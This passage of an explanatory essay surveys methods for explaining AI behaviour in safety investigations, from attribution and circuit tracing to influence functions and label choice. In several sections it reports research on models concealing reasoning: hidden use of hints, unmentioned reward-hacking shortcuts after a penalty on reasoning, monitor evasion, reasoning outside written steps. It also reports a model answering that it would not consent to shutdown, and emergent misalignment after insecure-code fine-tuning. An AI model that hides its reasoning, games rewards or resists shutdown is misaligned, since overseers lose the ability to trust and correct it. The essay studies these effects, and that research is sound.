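The proof works because the attribution depends partly on what the model does at the baseline, far from the image in question. One can give brightness any attribution by changing only how the model behaves further from the image, whether the model's score rises or falls with brightness near it. Two models can therefore have identical attributions but respond to a brighter jacket in opposite ways.

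Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether this worst-case result matters for networks that were not built to fool anyone. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, then varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at identifying both which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but on images every method performed about as badly as guessing.

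The image tests asked about single pixels, which wouldn't be useful to a crash investigator. Attributions for whole regions might do better in practice, but this isn't guaranteed, because the theorem also applies to groups of features. The theorem doesn't prevent the ventilator comparison from showing that two networks differ, but the comparison can't establish that a particular patient would have received a different prediction at another age.

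A simple way to find that out, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is to change the input and run the model again. This works well for SMIRK because its developers can render the same road with a different figure. If the score passes 0.448 only for taller figures, the investigator has learned that detection depends on height, which no saliency map could establish. Real crashes are harder to investigate this way because someone has to produce realistic altered images and decide which alterations to try, and the test will miss any cause that nobody thinks to vary.

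### Tracing the steps in between

Neither attribution nor repeated testing describes the computation between input and output. Early research on that computation found that image networks build some concepts in recognisable stages. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a unit that responds to cars back to earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels. The car unit responded most when the windows were above and the wheels below.

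Most neurons are harder to interpret because a single one may respond to several unrelated things. This makes a diagram of neurons nearly impossible to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that avoids this problem by tracing a language model's computation through a simplified replacement for the model. The result is an attribution graph, which takes several steps to build.

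The researchers first train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that do much of its processing. The second network has far more units than the original has neurons, but only a few are active at any time, so each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers label a unit by looking at the texts that activate it.

For a particular prompt, the researchers replace the original neurons with these units. They copy the model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words, from the original run, and add error terms to correct for differences between the units' output and the neurons' output. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With the attention pattern fixed, each unit's direct effect on another is a simple product, which software can calculate. The graph shows the input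 words, active units, error terms and possible outputs, with links for the effects between them. The researchers remove the weak links, group similar units and interpret what is left.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate the corresponding patterns in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

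Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas pattern with one for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step to reach its answer.

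A medical example is closer to safety-critical use. The researchers told the model about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis. A clinician reviewing the advice would want to know which diagnosis it was based on.

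The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs left out much of the computation. The error terms stand for unexplained processing, and copying the attention pattern means the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

A method that succeeds one time in four is impressive as research but a poor basis for accident investigation. Researchers can try many prompts and publish the cases they understand, whereas an investigator has to explain the output that caused the accident. An imitation of the model trained on ordinary inputs is also most likely to be wrong on unusual ones.

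Another approach is to train models that are easier to trace from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, they could isolate a small circuit and show that it was sufficient and necessary for the task. But such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, which for now rules the method out for large systems.

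### Reasons the model writes

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning takes minutes instead of hours and requires no special tools, but it explains the answer only if the written steps reflect what produced that answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without permission. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint was very probably the cause. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the rest, the models usually gave other reasons for the answer.

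In a second experiment, researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six sets of tasks their text mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Someone monitoring the text in those five sets would have missed almost every case.

These tests involved shortcuts that a model can take without writing anything down, and harder tasks may be different. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their intentions when they needed the written steps to reach the answer. So it seems reasonable to treat suspicious reasoning as evidence of a problem, but not to treat clean reasoning as evidence that there is none.

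Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that Google had accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over a small training run that did not contribute to any released model.

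The penalty might have looked like a success on that figure alone, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

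Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An investigator can learn little from a model's written reasoning without a record of how the developer trained the model, because a model trained to write acceptable reasons may write them even when they do not explain its behaviour.

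A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. The report is third-hand, but if it is right, even an accurate transcript of Astra's written steps would leave out some of its reasoning.

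### A car that has to use its reasons

The carmaker's equivalent of written reasoning would be a message such as "stopping for a stopped vehicle". A language model could write one after the event, but nothing would guarantee that the car had stopped for that reason. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) describe a system from the self-driving company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which the stated reason is a step in making the decision. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

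Their system, CW-Net, modifies a motion planner, the network that chooses a car's path. The original planner had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It generates several candidate paths and describes each one, together with the scene, as a list of numbers $z_i$. A final layer turns that list into a score for how human-like the path is, $r_i = R(z_i)$, and the car follows the path with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones:

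$$r'_i = R'\big(C(z_i)\big)$$

The first, $C$, gives the probability that each named concept, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist", applies. The second, $R'$, scores the path using only the output of $C$. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the new layers to match human labels for the concepts and the original planner's choices of path. In simulation, the modified planner drove about as well as the original, differing by less than 1% on every measure.

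On a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "Approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with almost the same readings. The explanation was wrong about the road, but it accurately reflected why the planner stopped the car, which is what an engineer needs to know to repair the planner.

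In a test with a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time, yet CW-Net's probability for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that separate rule-based safety software had overridden it. CW-Net had explained the planner correctly, but its explanation did not cover the safety software that stopped the car. Anyone judging the planner by the car's behaviour would have thought it handled cyclists well.

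The concept labels were much less reliable than the driving, with an average accuracy of 54%. The classifier caught 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. This casts doubt on the claim that the explanations are faithful. The path depends entirely on the numbers that $C$ produces, so those numbers are real causes. But a label such as "Close to cyclist" may not describe its number well, because a number that is so often high when its concept doesn't apply may also carry other information. The cone test is reassuring because the team checked the explanation by changing the scene, which a driver on a public road can't do.

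### Why does the model compute it that way?

CW-Net can report that a car stopped because the scene resembled the training scenarios labelled "Approaching stopped vehicle", but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why the planner processed the scene as similar. In the cyclist case, they suggest that the training data may have included too few scenarios with cyclists, or that the loss function for the concept labels may have worked badly. They also found that the planner's designers had given it no suitable input features for cyclists, although the car's perception system had detected the rider.

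These possibilities call for different fixes. For example, collecting more recordings of cyclists would do little to help a planner whose inputs barely represent them. A better saliency map or a complete attribution graph would not show which possibility is correct, because both describe the network only after training.

The same is true of the missed child, even if a trace showed exactly which units produced the 0.41. One obvious possible cause is the three adult figures in the training images, but the parameters contain no record of which images shaped them.

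## Can behaviour be traced to the training data?

An investigator who suspects that the three adult figures in the training data explain the detector's result can test this by changing the data. SMIRK's developers could add rendered images of children to the training set, retrain the detector and check whether the same image of the child on the country road now scores above 0.448. Data attribution methods are designed to answer such questions without retraining. They estimate how an output would have changed if the developers had left certain examples out of training or added others.

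### The cost of retraining

Retraining to test one suspicion is often feasible, especially for a small detector. Finding which training images mattered most is much harder, because it takes one retraining per image. The results are also noisy. A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the images. A different seed produces a somewhat different model from the same data, and this difference can hide the small effect of removing one image.

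*LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models to measure the effect of deleting each of 50 examples from a set of only 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing from each. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its attributions by retraining.

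### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, replace all this retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Let $z_i$ be a training image with its correct answer and $L(z_i,\theta)$ the loss on it. Now give one example, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m,\theta)\right]$$

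Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ cancels the example's original weight, which is the same as removing it. At a minimum the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the parameters start to move as the weight changes:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_m,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying by the step $-1/N$, and by the gradient of the loss on the image under investigation, gives the estimated change in that loss when $z_m$ is absent:

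$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m,\hat\theta)$$

The last term is the gradient of the training example's loss, which measures how strongly training on that example would shift each parameter. An image that the detector already handles almost perfectly has a small gradient and therefore little estimated influence.

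The Hessian, $H$, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Removing one example can shift the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but hardly at all where it is sharply curved, because moving them there quickly raises the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this difference.

The first gradient measures how the loss on the test image responds to each parameter. The model gave the missed child a score of 0.41, so the loss was $-\log 0.41$, or about 0.89. A loss below 0.80 would have meant a score above the cut-off. The investigator therefore looks for training images that would have lowered the loss by at least 0.09 if removed, or new images that would have done so if added.

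A toy model shows how accurate the estimate is in an easy case. Suppose the model has one parameter, which training with a squared loss sets to 5, the average of five 0s and five 10s. The formula predicts that removing one of the 10s will lower the parameter by 0.5, and the actual drop is 0.56.

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum. In neural networks, however, many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore use a modified curvature matrix in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. With this matrix, they estimate only how the example would shift the finished model if a penalty kept the model close to its current parameters and outputs. They expect this estimate to miss major reorganisations that happen during training.

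### What influence functions found in language models

SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 56 trillion entries. A large language model's Hessian is too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues treated the layers of the network as independent and approximated each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones. This let them apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous record of 300 million.

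In one test case, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's answer refusing to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, these texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert. The researchers concluded that the role-playing they studied came mainly from imitating similar passages, not from sophisticated planning.

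They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so a typical answer did not come from a handful of memorised passages. This makes it harder to trace a failure to a single example. The rankings are also incomplete, because the researchers could search only a fraction of the training data. They checked their estimates against the more limited question described above, so the agreement they found doesn't show that retraining without the Hal scene would have changed the answer.

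### Do the estimates match retraining?

Early research mostly found that the behaviour of large language models could not be traced to their training data. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to errors in approximating the curvature of the loss and uncertainty about whether training had converged. They also objected to defining influence by changes in a model's parameters, because such changes need not alter its behaviour.

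In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) got much better results by avoiding the Hessian. Their method works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the final output. They also fixed the random seed, so that the same data always produced the same model. They tested the method by repeatedly retraining without a random 1% of the training data and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for a language model that they fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples.

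For each output, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is a lot for general research but reasonable for an accident investigation, which may concern only one output. The predictions became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%. An investigator would also need the manufacturer to have kept the training data, the seed and the order of the examples.

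Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues got less encouraging results in *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), where they applied the same method to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the size of the numbers fixed the overflow, but the predictions still correlated weakly with the results of retraining (0.17 with one seed and 0.22 with another). For stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. Two of Ilyas and Engstrom's three tests involved fine-tuning an existing model, so the method may be better at explaining a late stage of training than the whole of it.

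Even the accurate rankings applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had almost nothing in common with the old one. *f-INE* (2025) reports similar instability in three older methods after researchers merely reshuffled the data. The importance of whole kinds of data did carry over between runs. Models trained without worked examples solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of data at random. A manufacturer should therefore be wary of blaming particular images, but it may be able to say with some confidence that the detector depends on a certain type of image.

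The top-ranked examples also may not contain what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) picked facts that a language model got right, such as which country a city belongs to. They removed the sentences that supported each fact, retrained the model, and kept only the facts that the new model got wrong. They then checked how many of the removed sentences appeared among the ten that influence functions ranked highest for the original model. The share was at most 35% for facts, but reached 86% for one grammatical construction.

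Many of the other top sentences were still related to the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. An investigator might likewise get a list of images that look relevant, with the same road or light, without finding out what the detector learned from them.

Tracing a fact to its source documents is harder when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When one document stated each fact, the method of Grosse and colleagues recovered 70% of the right documents. When 50 documents stated it, the method recovered 45%, and another popular method fell from about 90% to below 10%. Yu and colleagues attributed much of the problem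 to averaging over all the words in a document, when only a few carried the evidence. Scoring documents by their most influential words, together with a change to the loss function, raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Some of the failures are therefore due to flaws in current methods that researchers can fix.

### Why single influences do not add up

A safety investigator usually cares about groups of training examples, such as every image of one pedestrian or everything from one supplier. Adding up the influences of a group's members can give a badly wrong estimate of the group's effect. In the toy model, removing any one of the five 10s is estimated to lower the average by 0.5, which adds up to 2.5 for all five, but removing all five lowers it by 5, from 5 to 0. The sum is too small because each estimate assumes that the other four 10s are still there.

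SMIRK's training images are an extreme case of this because they show the same three adults repeatedly. Removing one image of the woman would barely change the detector, since many near-copies would remain. Each image of her could therefore have an influence close to zero, even though together they shaped much of how the detector recognises pedestrians.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether summing the estimated influences of individual training examples predicts the effect of removing them as a group. They used simple statistical models and removed groups that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The sums generally underestimated the effects but ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. They were surprised by this pattern and proved that it need not hold in general.

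For neural networks it often doesn't. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, built groups of similar examples and found that on the hardest tasks the summed influences were almost unrelated to the results of retraining. Their remedy adds a term for every pair of examples in the group $S$:

$$\Delta f(S) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j$$

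Here $f$ is the loss being examined, $H_f$ is its curvature, and $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ is the parameter shift associated with example $i$. The pair term is typically positive when two examples shift the model in similar ways and negative when they shift it in opposing ways. Including this term raised the correlation with retraining by up to 0.67.

The same correction made a large difference when Heo and colleagues used influence to choose training data. A language model fine-tuned on the examples with the highest individual influences solved 19% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 47% for randomly chosen examples, probably because the high-influence examples were too alike. When the pair term was included in the selection, the model solved 53%.

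These methods don't fully deal with the lack of children in the training images. A ranking of the training images can't include the missing ones. The formula can estimate the effect of adding one image of a child, but a useful repair might need thousands, and influence functions handle such large changes badly. For a network as small as SMIRK's, adding the images and retraining would be better.

### Same data, different behaviour

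If the developers retrained SMIRK on the same images with a new seed and the child then scored 0.52, the three adult figures could hardly be the whole explanation of the original miss.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such differences are common. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Nothing in the training process favours one of these models over another, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the developers get. The models may behave differently on inputs unlike the test data.

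In one example, D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a network that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The versions differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. They scored similarly on a standard test set of 3,712 images. Their scores varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain this ($p = 0.007$). In two versions that the researchers examined closely, the predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

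In a more recent retinal study, *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, researchers trained the same model with four random seeds. On familiar data, its agreement with the reference grades barely varied between seeds. On images from another collection, it caught 35% of the cases that needed referral when trained with the best seed and 16% with the worst. Both figures are poor, probably because of the data or the design, but the difference between them came from the seed, which was not chosen for any medical reason.

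D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures that the data make almost inevitable. Some photographs of skin lesions, for example, include ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious spots. Any model that does well on those photographs will tend to use the ink, whatever the seed. An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by retraining the model several times with different seeds. If ten versions of SMIRK all missed the child, the training images would be a likely cause, along with everything else the versions shared. If only three missed the child, the data allowed the failure but did not make it inevitable.

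Ilyas and Engstrom express this limit as an equation. Let $f$ be the output after training on a given dataset, which varies with the seed, and $\hat f$ the best prediction that anyone can make from the dataset alone. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first term to zero. The second term is the variation between seeds, which no account of the data will remove. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by fixing the seed, so they can explain one particular model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead ask how the data change the range of models that training might produce. An accident investigator needs the fixed-seed approach to explain the model in the car that crashed, while a manufacturer deciding what data to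 collect for the next version needs the distributional one.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Training data can also clearly cause behaviour that nobody would have predicted from reading the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen built for coding.

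Betley and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. This is good evidence that the original dataset caused the harmful answers, and because it comes from retraining, it doesn't depend on the accuracy of influence functions. But it doesn't explain why flawed code should affect answers about anything else. The educational version makes this especially puzzling, since a reviewer who looked only at the code would have found flaws in both the original and the educational datasets.

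*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for the connection inside the models by comparing a model's internal activity before and after this kind of fine-tuning. It found features that correspond to types of character, and a feature for a toxic character most strongly controlled the harmful answers. On this account, the model learned to write like someone who would hand over dangerous code without a warning, and such a character also gives bad advice on other subjects. This would explain why the educational framing made such a difference.

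*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust these findings are. Its experiments reproduced the harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, but the results were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to correct the models almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly move the models into misbehaviour and back. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the misbehaviour, so the character explanation is promising but unsettled.

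If the sceptics are right, reading the data is an even worse way to predict behaviour, because few reviewers would think to check the length of the answers. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its discharge letters should test it on subjects that don't appear in them.

Combining data attribution with a look inside the model may help. Influence functions normally estimate how a training example affects the loss for a particular answer. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead estimates how it affects an internal concept. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, the usual approach picks out examples related to the general subject of the question, while the new one more directly finds the examples behind the trait. For the insecure code, an analyst could ask which examples strengthened the toxic character, but only after someone had noticed the harmful answers and found a feature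 that accounted for them.

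## How do people's choices end up in a model's behaviour?

People decide what a model will predict and which answers count as correct when experts disagree. Even a perfect list of the training examples behind an output would not show who made those decisions. The data may also reflect how doctors or drivers behaved long before anyone thought of training a model on the records. After training, someone has to choose the score at which the system acts.

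### Choosing what to predict

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs. The places are expensive, so algorithms help decide who gets them. Medical records contain no single measure of need, so the maker of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict each patient's healthcare costs for the following year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that this choice put Black patients at a large disadvantage.

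The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

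The algorithm did not use race, and it was good at predicting cost, the task its makers had set. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs.

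The researchers isolated the effect of the label by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The last model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

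Predicting cost was a defensible choice, since the programme existed partly to save money and the rest of the industry also predicted cost. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it reproduced their finding on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2019 they were planning to add the improvement to a later version of the product.

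Feature attribution would probably not have exposed this problem. It might have shown that past costs mattered, but that is unsurprising in a model that predicts future costs. Accuracy figures for separate groups, which the AI Act will require of some providers, would have helped only if someone had measured accuracy against health, because the algorithm looked fair when measured against cost.

### Learning from what doctors did

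In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the model's prediction would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

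The project noticed the problem because this model consisted of readable rules. The project's neural networks were more accurate. On one dataset, they had an 86% chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and it knew ways to correct this. But it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

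Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate type of readable model. It calculates the probability of death $p$ by adding a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

This model ranked patients slightly better than all the alternatives tested. It learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the original project had not recognised. Because each term is separate, a clinician can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

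The correction is another human choice. Few asthma patients in the records went without intensive treatment, so the records can't show how high the risk would be without it, and a clinician has to supply a figure. Whether the model needs correcting at all depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the original model as correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

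Unlike in the 1990s, a team working with tables of patient data can now build a model that doctors can read and edit without giving up much accuracy. This doesn't help much with SMIRK's detector, because an engineer would learn almost nothing about pedestrians from a curve for each pixel.

### Settling disagreements between experts

A patient's costs and survival are at least matters of record. The correct answer for a medical image is often an expert's opinion, and experts disagree. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists independently label 650 chest X-rays. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form is

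$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the readers agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.67 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.15 for atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses.

A senior radiologist settled the two readers' disagreements. Fytas and colleagues checked whether simple rules would have given the same labels. Counting atelectasis as present if either reader saw it matched the senior radiologist's labels closely, with a kappa of about 0.90. Requiring both readers to see it gave a kappa of only 0.21. The senior radiologist had apparently sided mostly with whichever reader reported the finding. Under the stricter rule, the same X-rays and readers would have given a model far fewer positive examples to learn from.

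The researchers showed that the choice of labels can decide which model looks best, though they did not train models on these competing labels. They ranked models against the settled image labels and against labels taken from the patients' written reports. For atelectasis, the two rankings of one group of fine-tuned models had a correlation of about 0.21. Neither set of labels is simply the truth, because the radiologists who labelled the images had no access to the patients' histories, whereas those who write reports normally do.

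*Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) compared a skin-cancer tool trained on one dermatologist's labels with the same tool trained on a statistical consensus. For one visual pattern, the consensus version made 28 detections that the other version missed, while the reverse happened 6 times. The tool's behaviour therefore depended on whose judgement it learned from, though we can't tell from these counts which version was right.

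Majority voting is a common way to settle labels, and it can let less experienced raters overrule an expert. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a senior surgeon, a trainee surgeon and a graduate student rated 1,018 images. All three agreed on 47.2% of them. A two-to-one vote settled nearly all the others, so the trainee and the student could outvote the senior surgeon.

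Combining experts' opinions often improves accuracy. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach*, a model trained on labels that specialists agreed on scored 87.05 out of 100, compared with 84.82 for the best model trained on one person's labels, even though it had fewer training images. But developers who drop every image on which experts disagree may lose the hardest cases. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses an alternative called soft labelling, which preserves the disagreement by recording a probability for each possible answer.

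Feedback on text raises the same difficulty, since developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) collected judgements on whether passages of medical text contained an error. The first annotators usually found no errors, while medical experts and fact checkers usually found one. The groups judged different subsets of the text, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who relied only on the first group could reward answers that a doctor would reject.

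### Moving the cut-off

A simple invented model of the scores from SMIRK's detector can show what a cut-off other than 0.448 would have done. Suppose that at 0.448 the detector misses exactly 7% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 0.1% of the images that contain none. Suppose also that the log-odds of the scores, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group of images. At a cut-off of $t$, the error rates are then

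$$\text{miss}(t) = \Phi\Big(\ln\tfrac{t}{1-t} - 1.267\Big), \qquad \text{false}(t) = 1 - \Phi\Big(\ln\tfrac{t}{1-t} + 3.299\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and the two constants make the rates 7% and 0.1% when $t$ is 0.448.

| Cut-off | Pedestrians missed per 1,000 | False detections per 10,000 images without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 17 | 71 |
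| 0.40 | 47 | 19 |
| 0.448 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.40, the detector would have reported the child who scored 0.41. But if a fleet's detectors checked 1,000 pedestrians and a million other objects a day, lowering the cut-off from 0.448 to 0.40 would prevent 23 misses and add about 900 false detections a day. SMIRK's later checks would reject some of these false detections, but changing the cut-off can't reduce both kinds of error at once without a better detector.

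A cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad each error is. If a score $p$ were the true probability that the object is a pedestrian, braking would do less expected harm than not braking whenever

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

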